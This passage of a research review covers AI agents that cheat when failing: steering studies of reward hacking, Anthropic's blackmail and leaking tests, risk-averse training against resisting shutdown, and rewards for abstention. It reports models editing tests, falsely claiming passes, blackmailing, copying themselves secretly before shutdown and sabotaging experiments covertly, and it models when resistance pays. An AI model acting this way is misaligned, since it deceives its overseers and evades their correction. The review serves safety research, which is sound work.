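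Some of the rise may have come from the model planning to cheat. The reading peaked just after the model first edited a test, and readings along the directions for guilt and shame rose too. Steering experiments give better evidence that the representation affects cheating.

| Steering strength | Cheating on the first task | Cheating on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | – |
| −0.375 | 10% | – |
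| −0.25 | 39% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| None | 97% | 41% |
| +0.125 | – | 75% |
| +0.25 | – | 87% |

At a strength of −0.25, subtracting the desperation direction cut cheating to 64%, while subtracting a random direction had no effect. Subtracting the nostalgia direction also cut cheating, to 83%, so part of the effect may be unrelated to failure.

At −0.25, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it often kept trying honest repairs until it ran out of submissions. At −0.5, it reported that failing tests had passed in 13 of 20 runs. It had stopped cheating because it no longer recognised its failures, which could make it look safer while making it less reliable.

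These doses were also much larger than the natural changes in task badness. The rise before cheating was about a tenth of the 0.25 dose. Even a dose of −0.125, about five times the size of the natural rise, reduced cheating only from 97% to 83%. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural changes in task badness probably explain only part of ordinary cheating. However, they steered at a single layer of the model, which may understate the role of task badness.

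The other two models behaved differently. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated. Subtracting it reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, steering changed the cheating rate on ImpossibleBench from 42% to as low as 20% and as high as 56%. It had no effect on a business task whose instructions did not make clear whether copying a competitor's work was forbidden.

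### When calm makes a model more destructive

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a run in which a broken tool returned nothing 847 times in a row. The "desperate" reading gradually rose to a high level as the model tried increasingly strange ways to get an answer out, including writing it into file names. The model ended by drafting and redrafting an apology that admitted it had failed.

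Destructive actions showed the opposite pattern from cheating. Anthropic collected cases from its own use of the model in which the model had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. It then restarted an earlier version of the model from the point just before each action. Steering with "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while "frustration" and "paranoia" made them less common. Without steering, positive emotion readings were also higher before destructive actions. Anthropic's explanation is that negative emotions make the model stop and think about the risks.

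Deleting someone's files can do more damage than altering a programming test, so these actions are closer to an insolvent bank's gambles. The results therefore count against a general rule that distress makes models reckless. A calm model may try to push through an obstacle, which would cause harm even when the model is not failing.

Anthropic also compared the model before and after its later stages of training, and found that task cheating had increased while destructive actions had decreased modestly. The researchers struggled to link these changes to particular internal representations, but traced some of them to training data that had reinforced very similar behaviour. For those changes, this reinforcement is a simpler explanation than desperation.

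### Submitting an unfinished answer

A model that is running into trouble may also stop too early. In *Polished but Unresolved*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B plan trips using search tools. It often submitted a polished plan that failed to meet the user's requirements. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to distinguish moments just before these bad submissions from moments before good submissions and moments when the model was still making progress. Given one moment before a bad submission and one comparison moment, the probe scored the first higher about 92% of the time. The researchers call what it detects "late-stage pressure".

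Steering against this pressure had a modest effect, but adding information to the prompt had a large one.

| Change | Continued working instead of submitting |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Steering against pressure | 35–41% |
| A list of unmet requirements | 70% |
| A next step for each unmet requirement | 78% |
| Both | 87% |

The added text told the model which requirements it had not met. The model may have been about to submit because it had wrongly classed the task as finished, in which case "pressure" is a misleading name. Chen and colleagues say their results are not a complete causal explanation, and that missing evidence or earlier planning mistakes could also lead to early submission. Stopping early also isn't a larger gamble, because the model gives up chances to improve its answer.

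They also built a system that monitors the probe during a task. It steers the model when pressure is moderate and has the model list unmet requirements and next steps when pressure is high. This raised Qwen3-14B's combined planning score from 19.0% to 22.6% in the basic set-up, although no plan was completely correct with or without the system.

### Suppressing cheating from inside

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used similar methods to prevent cheating in Qwen3.5-27B. They got one direction by comparing passages where the model planned to cheat with passages where it declined. They could cap this direction instead of always subtracting it. When the reading p is above the cap τ, the method subtracts p − τ, and otherwise it changes nothing. They also trained a direction to make honest statements more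 likely and cheating statements less likely.

| Method | Cheated on impossible tasks | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Written rules against cheating in the prompt | 2% | 77% |
| Cap on the cheating direction | 3% | 77% |
| Trained direction added throughout | 0% | 82% |

The last two rows show two of the best settings among many. Each rate comes from 60 runs, so the small differences between the three methods could be chance. The written rules lost most of their benefit when a single sentence told the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. Meek and colleagues treat this as an advantage of steering, but did not test steering against the same sentence.

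At a new strength, the direction also reduced cheating outside programming, from 42% to 28% on ordinary language tasks. But the model was stuck both when it cheated and when it declined to, so the method can stop the cheating without removing whatever made the model consider it.

### Emotions, forecasts and incentives

These experiments show that changing a representation can cause a model to cheat, but not that the representation is the usual cause of cheating. Jhaveri and colleagues describe a study in which steering with a "pain" direction raised the rate of harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%. Prompts that raised the reading along that direction without steering never led to a harmful choice.

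These findings also do not show that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, which may belong to a user or a fictional character. They found no lasting pattern of activity that represented the assistant's own mood. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that such vectors look more like learned concepts than emotions. Fear narrows people's attention and speeds up their decisions, but Goldenberg and Gross see no comparable reorganisation in the model.

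Jhaveri and colleagues argue that incentives cannot fully explain the blackmail results, because steering changed the model's behaviour without changing its goals or its understanding of the situation. But steering might have changed the model's estimate of p, its chance of succeeding by careful means. The harm inequality for pass-fail rewards implies that a vector that lowered that estimate would increase cheating by strengthening the model's incentive to cheat.

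Models seem to represent something like p. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. Steering towards low values made the model doubt its answers to maths problems and try other approaches, while steering towards high values made it persist. Low expected success can therefore lead to a sensible change of plan.

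Task badness may differ from the value direction. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found almost no overlap between task badness and their version of the value direction, but this is weak evidence because the two methods differ. More importantly, Qwen3.6-27B cheated less when steered at −0.25 while still recognising that the tests were impossible. This suggests that steering changed its willingness to cheat more than its forecast. However, the model also kept submitting honest repairs, so it may have acted as if a repair could still work.

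Evidence from unsteered models fits both accounts. Jhaveri and colleagues found that repeatedly rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers made the model 38 percentage points more likely to read an answer key. The rejections could have produced a state like frustration, but they also gave the model evidence that its answers were failing. Further training on the model's own narrated solutions reduced rule-breaking even after identical rejections. The training may have changed how the model responds to failure, or made it more reluctant to break rules.

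An experiment could separate the two accounts by varying how many times models fail and, separately, whether they are told that cheating can still earn a pass. If only incentives matter, models told that it can't should not cheat, however often they have failed. If failure produces a state that makes models cheat, some cheating should remain, and subtracting task badness should reduce it. These steering experiments show that steering can make models cheat more, but none tested whether it makes them choose a riskier option over a safe one with a better average result.

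## AI systems that expect to be shut down or replaced

An AI system could end up with goals that its developers did not intend, and then learn that they plan to replace it. It can comply or it can resist, for example by copying itself to an outside computer or blackmailing the person in charge. Resisting is better for it when

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C,

where p is its chance of success, and S, F and C are the values it places on successful resistance, failed resistance and compliance.

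Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, while failure and replacement are both worth nothing. With a 2% chance of success, resisting is worth 2 on average and complying is worth 0, so the AI resists. It would do so at any chance above zero. It is like a war leader who expects prison after any defeat, however small. If a failed attempt does 10 units of harm to people and a successful one does 1,000, the average harm is about 30, while the AI's average gain is only 2.

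Developers could try to make failure worse for the AI. It would comply if the penalty for failing were more than about 2, but a system that is about to be deleted may have nothing left to lose. They could instead reward compliance by promising the AI resources to use for its own goals. An AI that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is worth twice as much, needs a reward above 2. If it values resources at their square root, success is worth 10 to it and a 2% chance of success is worth 0.2. Any reward above 0.04 is enough, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2.

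The second AI is risk-averse in resources, so a small offer would be enough to get it to comply. It would still resist if it were offered nothing, because 0.2 is more than 0.

### The case for risk-averse AIs

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, argues that developers should train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, as a safeguard in case their goals turn out wrong. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100. The proposed target is a value function such as

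u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. The function never rises above 1, however large w becomes. This is an advantage over the square root, with which the necessary payment grows in proportion to the prize. An AI with this function also doesn't become bolder as it gets richer.

Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world and a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment if it cooperates. An offer of $394, equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day, is enough to make it cooperate. If it thinks its chance of taking over is only 2%, about $4 is enough. But if it thinks payment is less likely than a successful takeover, no sum is enough.

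An AI that is too risk-averse might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

Forethought suggests several ways to train AI systems to be risk-averse. Developers could describe the trait in the documents they use to shape a model's character, or train the model on hypothetical choices between gambles. They could also offer it real choices, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, reward whichever option fits the intended degree of risk aversion, and let it spend the winnings. Finally, they could add payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, using a formula that makes the highest-reward behaviour also the best choice for a risk-averse AI.

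*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested the first method on four open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to respond as it would with that description in its prompt. The Gemma models came close to matching the prompted versions, while the Qwen models improved much less on the main test. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for Qwen models trained directly on the original questions.

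The training also had side effects. One Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested how risk-averse it was. All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which might make promises of later payment less attractive to them.

Some models are already mildly cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued gambles at about 5% below their average payoff when the stakes were low, and about 15% below when the stakes reached $10 million. An AI with Forethought's example function would value an even chance of $100 at 24% below its average payoff.

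### Three objections

An AI trained to be cautious with small sums may not be cautious when it has a chance to take over the world, and nobody can safely train it on real chances of that kind. Developers can partly test whether caution carries over to higher stakes, for example by training a model on prizes below $1,000 and testing it on prizes up to $100,000. According to Dhoot and colleagues, Kristina Zhang and others found that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over partly to astronomically high ones. But the choices were hypothetical, and the model was told the odds. An AI that already had large ambitions and understood its situation could also give cautious answers only until its developers deployed it. Forethought acknowledges this danger but argues that risk aversion is simple enough for a model to learn before it could form such a plan.

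An AI may also doubt that anyone will pay. Its developers control most of the information it sees, people will probably make it false offers, and a promise about the distant future may not be kept if society changes a lot. If the AI in the first example thought it had only a 10% chance of being paid, the linear version would need a payment of 20 instead of 2, and the square-root version would need 4 instead of 0.04. Small payments help because a developer can make them often and build a record of keeping its word.

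All-or-nothing goals are harder to deal with. Suppose the AI places no value on anything less than 100. A payment of 4 is then worthless to it, as $60 would be to the roulette player who must have $100 by tonight. To compete with a 2% chance of successful resistance, developers would have to offer more than a 2% chance of the full 100. Forethought answers that an AI can't have a goal like this if it understands what resources can buy and really does prefer small certain sums to large gambles. That is reasonable, but it depends on the AI's choices in training being sincere and carrying over to much higher stakes.

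### Anthropic's blackmail tests

The blackmail scenario used in the steering experiments comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, the email assistant that could use an executive's affair to stop him from replacing it. In the main version, Alex has instructions to serve American interests, but the company is adopting a more global strategy that the replacement system supports.

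In other versions, Anthropic removed either the threat or the conflict. With only the threat, Alex had no assigned goal, and the emails described the new system as having the same priorities. With only the conflict, Alex was guaranteed not to be shut down, and could leak confidential military designs to a company that shared its goal.

| Model | Blackmail, threat and conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Leak, conflict only |
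|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked anything, in 1 of 100 runs. The threat and the conflict therefore caused the behaviour. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

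GPT-4.1's results match the calculation's prediction for a system that acts only to achieve its assigned goal. Without such a goal, stopping its replacement would serve no purpose. Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in most of the runs without an assigned goal. In these runs, models sometimes treated the description of the new system as unreliable, and sometimes simply asserted that they had to preserve themselves.

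Anthropic designed the scenario to leave no good alternative. Employees had already failed to change the executive's mind, the board could not be reached, and his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The affair stood out among a small number of emails, which may have suggested to the models that they were supposed to use it. Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, telling a small model that all strategies were acceptable raised its blackmail rate from 18% to 68%.

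The models may also have realised that the situation was fictional. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. Claude blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test. This suggests that realistic scenarios could produce more blackmail, although a model's stated belief may not determine its actions.

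These results show that many models from 2025 would choose serious harm over failure when they had no other apparent way to succeed. They don't show how low the chance of success could fall before the models stopped choosing harm, because Anthropic did not vary the odds that blackmail would work or offer the models anything for complying. An experiment that varied both the odds and the reward for complying would directly test whether models weigh one against the other.

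### What later models do

Many newer models no longer choose blackmail in this scenario. Every Claude model released from October 2025 to May 2026 scored zero on Anthropic's tests, according to The Next Web (2026). *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models and found harmful behaviour in at most 1% of runs for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models, even when the prompt said that no human would review their actions. But in a scenario with a lethal option, DeepSeek V3.2 chose it in every run.

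Anthropic attributes the earlier behaviour to a gap in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. They think the model therefore treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in fiction. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

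Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples of an AI advising users about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well, with far less data. The odds and rewards in the test scenarios had not changed, so incentives alone cannot explain the models' behaviour.

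Low scores on a well-known test may not carry over to other situations. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which repeated the blackmail and leaking scenarios, concludes that a real test needs harder, less public scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that weakening Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. The paper also describes a new simulation in which a user told Gemini 3.1 Pro to wind up its work before a shutdown. The model had instructions to comply, but it first copied its memory files to a public blog. When the user told it to remove the copy, it made a secret one elsewhere. The researchers were searching for failures, so this case does not show how often models do this.

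### Would a capable system be too competent to cause a disaster?

Competence prevents mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files or overlooking a danger, but it doesn't stop an agent from accepting a danger it understands. The AI with a 2% chance of success resists even though it knows it will probably fail, just as an agent may knowingly take a risk when the harm inequality favours taking it.

In one fictional case from Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment from investors without mentioning that it might be fraud. In another run it recognised the problem and refused, so a more perceptive model might have avoided the harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, deliberately sabotaged an experiment it objected to, and greater skill would only have made the sabotage harder to detect. It reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the researchers, so it secretly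 replaced a file to make the experiment do nothing. It sabotaged the work covertly in 11 of 20 runs.

The argument from competence is still partly right. A capable system can often find a permitted way to reach its goal, which makes compliance more valuable to it. It can also gain by waiting. Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of resisting successfully today and would have a 30% chance in a year if it were still in use, which is 80% likely. If success is worth 100, waiting is worth 24 and acting now is worth 2. A competent AI would therefore avoid most of the desperate attempts that a less patient one might make.

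If the AI is going to be replaced tonight, it no longer has that reason to wait, because waiting is worth nothing and acting now is still worth 2. A more capable AI is also more likely to succeed if it resists, so a very capable one may resist because it expects to win, not as a desperate gamble. Forethought accepts that payments would not restrain an AI that is more confident of taking over than of being paid, and expects them to work mainly on earlier, weaker systems.

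### An agent that only wants to finish its task

An agent can also resist replacement without wanting power or caring about its own survival. Suppose its only goal is to finish repairing a database. If it expects its replacement to have a 90% chance of finishing the job, resisting helps only if its own chance would be higher. But if nobody will finish the repair after a shutdown, a 2% chance of finishing it by resisting can again be enough reason to resist.

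An agent that only wants to repair a database has much less to gain from taking over the world than one that wants unlimited resources, because it needs nothing more once the database works. But money would not persuade it to accept shutdown unless the money would get the database repaired. A credible plan for someone else to finish the repair would remove its reason to resist, if it cares about the result and not about doing the repair itself.

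Anthropic's leaking scenario shows that models can act harmfully without being threatened. All 16 models leaked the designs at least some of the time, although they were not going to be shut down and had nothing to gain for themselves. Claude Opus 4 leaked them 84% of the time when its assigned goal was to promote individual autonomy and 2% of the time when it was to put ethical principles first.

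*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* argues that what looks like a survival instinct often comes from ambiguous instructions. It cites experiments in which models accepted shutdown every time in simple scenarios when their instructions contained no conflicting goals. In its own version of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never chose the harmful action, while Gemini 3.0 Pro chose it most often. Rules that clearly ranked the model's goals reduced harm more than warnings or threats did. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because several of the models in Anthropic's original tests resorted to blackmail without any assigned goal. But it is a plausible explanation when an agent has strong instructions to finish a task and none about what to do if someone tells it to stop.

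## Rewarding honest failure and abstention

An agent that expects to fail has less reason to gamble if admitting failure leaves it better off than a bad bet would. Employers and AI developers can arrange this by changing the reward for poor results or by rewarding the agent for stopping. Either change can also weaken the agent's incentive to succeed.

### Pay that gives no reward for added risk

Suppose a manager earns 20% of any profit above $10 million, and her profit stands at exactly $10 million near the end of the year. If she makes an even bet of $5 million, her expected profit stays the same but her expected bonus rises from nothing to $500,000. If she earned 10% of all profit instead, she would expect $1 million with or without the bet, and any bet that lost money on average would lower her expected pay.

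*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) shows that this holds generally. In the model, an agent can freely add noise to his results as long as their average stays the same. Wherever his payoff is convex, he adds noise and earns more on average, while the employer gains nothing from the extra pay. The employer therefore does best with a contract that makes the agent's payoff nowhere convex. If the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, the best contract is linear.

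Pay has to keep falling at the same rate down to the worst possible result. Suppose the manager has a salary of $200,000, gains 10% of any profit and gives up 10% of any loss, but can never be paid less than zero. Her pay reaches zero at a loss of $2 million, and larger losses take nothing more from her, so a manager who is $12 million down has the same reason to gamble as before.

Pay based on results can also reward hidden risk. Suppose a fund manager with $100 million sells insurance against a rare event. Each year he has a 91% chance of gaining 10% and otherwise loses everything, so he makes nothing for his investors on average. If he charges 20% of profits, he still earns $2 million in the first good year, and he has a 62% chance of going five years without a loss. In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) prove that no pay scheme based only on past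 returns can separate such managers from skilled ones. Postponing bonuses, or taking them back after a loss, doesn't solve the problem unless investors can see what the manager is doing with their money.

Makarov and Plantin (2015) are more hopeful in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*. The managers in their model have a profitable strategy but may take hidden risks to look more skilled than they are. A long-term contract can deter them from taking these risks by changing when they are paid, depending on their results so far.

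### Paying for early bad news

The trader described earlier is $12 million down and has a 20% chance of saving his job with one more bet. If the job is worth $1 million to him, the bet is worth $200,000 to him. The bank could offer him $250,000 to close his positions and leave. He would accept, and the bank would avoid a bet that costs it $3 million on average.

But severance pay also makes a large loss less frightening earlier in the year, just as forgiving voters make starting a war less risky for a leader. Inderst and Mueller (2010), in *CEO Replacement under Private Information*, show that a board has to raise both severance pay and ordinary pay if it wants a failing chief executive to be honest about the failure. Levitt and Snyder (1997) describe another drawback in *Is No News Bad News?* An employer who cancels a project after an early warning never learns how it would have turned out,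 and so loses evidence of how hard the agent worked.

The offer also has to come early. Once a trader has falsified records, as Nick Leeson did, no ordinary severance payment can make up for the risk of prison. If a bank is lenient about losses that are reported promptly, its traders have a reason to report them before they falsify any records.

Supervisors can take over a bank before its owners want to gamble. The bank in the example has deposits of 100 and a gamble that adds 20 to its assets or takes away 35. Its owners prefer the gamble only when the assets exceed the deposits by less than about 8.6. If supervisors take over when the assets fall to 109 and return the remaining 9 to the owners, the owners never come to prefer the gamble and the insurer loses nothing. This works only if the supervisors know what the assets are worth.

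### When a model should answer

AI developers face a similar choice when they decide what a model should earn for abstaining, which means declining to answer or to continue, and saying so. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. A model with a probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L if it answers, so answering pays when

p > L / (1 + L).

If L is 1, the threshold is 50%, and if L is 3, it is 75%. At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.2 when L is 1 and −0.6 when L is 3.

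If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and every guess is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models state falsehoods confidently. Most training and benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong, so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know. The paper proposes penalising errors, giving neutral or partial credit for abstaining, and telling the model what the penalty is.

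A developer can also give the model a reward of *a* for abstaining, which raises the threshold to (*L* + *a*)/(1 + *L*). *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to a larger penalty. With *L* = 1, a reward of 0.5 has the same effect as raising *L* to 3.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used rewards of this kind to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on factual questions. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The table shows the model's results when it could consult retrieved documents.

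| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. Switching to a reward of +0.5 for abstaining reduced right answers by about 10 points and wrong answers by about 24. On questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining abstained 84.5% of the time.

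Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the best score, measured as right answers minus wrong ones. But this score weights the outcomes exactly as the recommended reward does, so the comparison favours 0. A hospital that considers a wrong answer much worse than no answer might prefer +0.5.

### How often leading models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis tests models on hard factual questions, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) reports that at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero in 2025, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

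Leading models also differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of abstaining on the questions they don't get right. This rate excludes the questions a model gets right, so a model with a higher rate can still give fewer wrong answers overall. For example, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly and half of the rest incorrectly is wrong on 15% of all questions, while one that answers 20% correctly and a quarter of the rest incorrectly is wrong on 20%. Still, the wide differences suggest that a model can be capable without guessing often.

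### When training teaches a model to stop answering

A penalty for wrong answers can also teach a model to abstain on everything. Suppose L is 3, and a model gets half of its training questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. It should answer the easy questions, which earns 0.6 on average, and abstain on the hard ones, where answering averages −2.2. But if it can't yet tell them apart well, training makes it less likely to answer any question, because the average loss on hard questions is larger than the average gain on easy ones. Its average reward rises from −0.8 to 0 as it stops answering, so its developer may think that training is going well.

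Che and colleagues explain why the model may then stay silent. If it answers with probability P, the reward's effect on that tendency is proportional to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The usual penalty for moving too far from the original behaviour has an effect that contains the same factor, so its pull back towards that behaviour weakens too.

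The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on a mixture of questions where answering everything lost points. They tested it on 500 questions that it still got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers removed the rewards for the hard training questions, the probability stayed at 100%. In a single run with a larger model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model resumed answering many of the questions.

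Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL may have avoided this because a model could answer all of its training questions without losing points overall. The model in the table above did give more right answers than wrong ones before training.

GRPO can also change the threshold the developer chose. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains one answer and seven abstentions. After GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, the answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever L is. The model therefore learns to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer set L to 3 so that it would answer only above 75%.

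Even a small reward for abstaining can make an agent stop answering almost entirely. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Right answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0. With no reward for abstaining, an agent trained without worked examples abstained 1.7% of the time and got 49.3% of the questions right. When abstaining earned 0.05, it abstained 99.9% of the time and got no questions right. In theory, a reward of 0.05 should deter only attempts with less than a 5% chance of success. But the agent's chances may have been that low early in training, when it had barely learned to search, and an agent that stops trying can't improve.

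Chen and Li analyse this race between learning and giving up on mathematics problems with a token limit. A model can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by writing until it reaches the limit. In their simplified version, L is 1 and only 20% of the model's attempts succeed at first. With one assumed speed of learning, the model recovers only if it starts by attempting more than 36% of the problems. If it starts at 25%, it eventually stops attempting them, and its success rate stalls at about 31%, below the 50% needed to make trying worthwhile.

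### Deciding whether to give the answer afterwards

One way to avoid the collapse is to have the model answer every question in training and report its confidence. Che and colleagues score the reported confidence, c, with the formula

1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model scores best by reporting its true chance of being right. The developer can then withhold low-confidence answers when the model is in use.

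On its own, this score would reward failing on purpose. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.79 if it tries its best and reports 30% confidence. It can score 1 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0%. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward of more than 1 for a right answer. If that reward is 2, the model averages 1.39 by trying its best, compared with 1 for failing on purpose.

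In three runs, this method raised the share of questions the small model answered from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the model's confidence from its activations, so the result doesn't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

Developers can instead train a model only for right answers and estimate its confidence separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared this approach with TruthRL on three models and three sets of questions, and found that TruthRL's reward for abstaining gave developers little control. Changing the reward from −0.5 to +0.5 should have raised the confidence a model needed before answering from 25% to 75%, but the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases.

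Their own method lets the developer choose that share after training. When it answered as many questions as TruthRL, its error rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. TruthRL was no better at choosing when to abstain than a good confidence estimate applied to the original model. The original model had wrongly answered about 84% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, and the figure for the confidence estimate was almost the same. TruthRL outperformed that simpler method because its answers were better.

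Even when training goes well, withholding answers means losing some correct ones. Chen and Li trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding only correct answers, then withheld the answers containing the most improbable tokens. On one set of hard problems, this cut wrong submissions from 30.3% to 5.8%. However, they withheld answers to about 37% of the problems, and roughly a third of those answers were correct.

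### Giving agents a way to stop

An agent that is failing a task needs a permitted way to stop. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as a contributing pattern. Tasks that no model had solved before made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the agents' discussion on a channel they had improvised. The agents also continued the intrusion for days after finding the correct answer, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI proposed rewarding agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

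A simple instruction to stop works in some settings. ImpossibleBench alters tests so that models can pass them only by cheating. Its strictest prompt, which told models to stop and explain the fault, almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems. On repairs to large programs, a similar change to the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

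Zhong and colleagues then let the models end a large repair by submitting a short phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The models also solved slightly fewer of the original, solvable tasks. In the ordinary set-up, a model that reported a fault still got more turns and more messages about failed tests, so being able to stop immediately may have reduced cheating as much as being allowed to ask for help.

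### A channel for reporting faults

In August 2026, Gomez tested a reporting tool on eight models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. The models worked on nine programming problems whose tests rejected some valid solutions or contained errors. In some runs they could report the fault to an independent authority, in some they had a written policy against cheating, and in some they had both. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

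| What the models received | Cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A short instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six models stopped cheating, and all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. One of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more than usual when it had only one of the two measures.

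The combination had no detectable effect on cost. The models solved 52.5% of the problems with it and 50.6% without it, but the experiment was too small to detect a change of less than about 10 percentage points in the solution rate. The definition of cheating was also strict. In more than a third of the cases counted as cheating across the four main conditions, the model had edited a test file but also submitted a correct solution.

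Models often noticed a fault without reporting it. Across all runs, they expressed concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments 44% of the time, but in their submitted answer only 12% of the time. They used the reporting tool in 16% of runs when they had it alone and 26% when they also had the policy. The prompt included the advice that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests", so the effect came partly from that advice and not just from having the tool.

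The models named the actual fault in 153 of 154 reports. Every problem in the runs with the tool had a real fault, so the trial could not measure how often models would report a fault in a sound test. Reporting also earned nothing and didn't end the task, so a model could report the fault and still go on to solve the problem. These results are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if developers rewarded agents for stopping.

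In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave two models a task with no honest solution. The models had to set up software that needed a package they could not obtain, and they could make the tests pass only by inventing a replacement or changing the tests.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus cheated | GPT-5.6 Luna cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
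| Reporting tool | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
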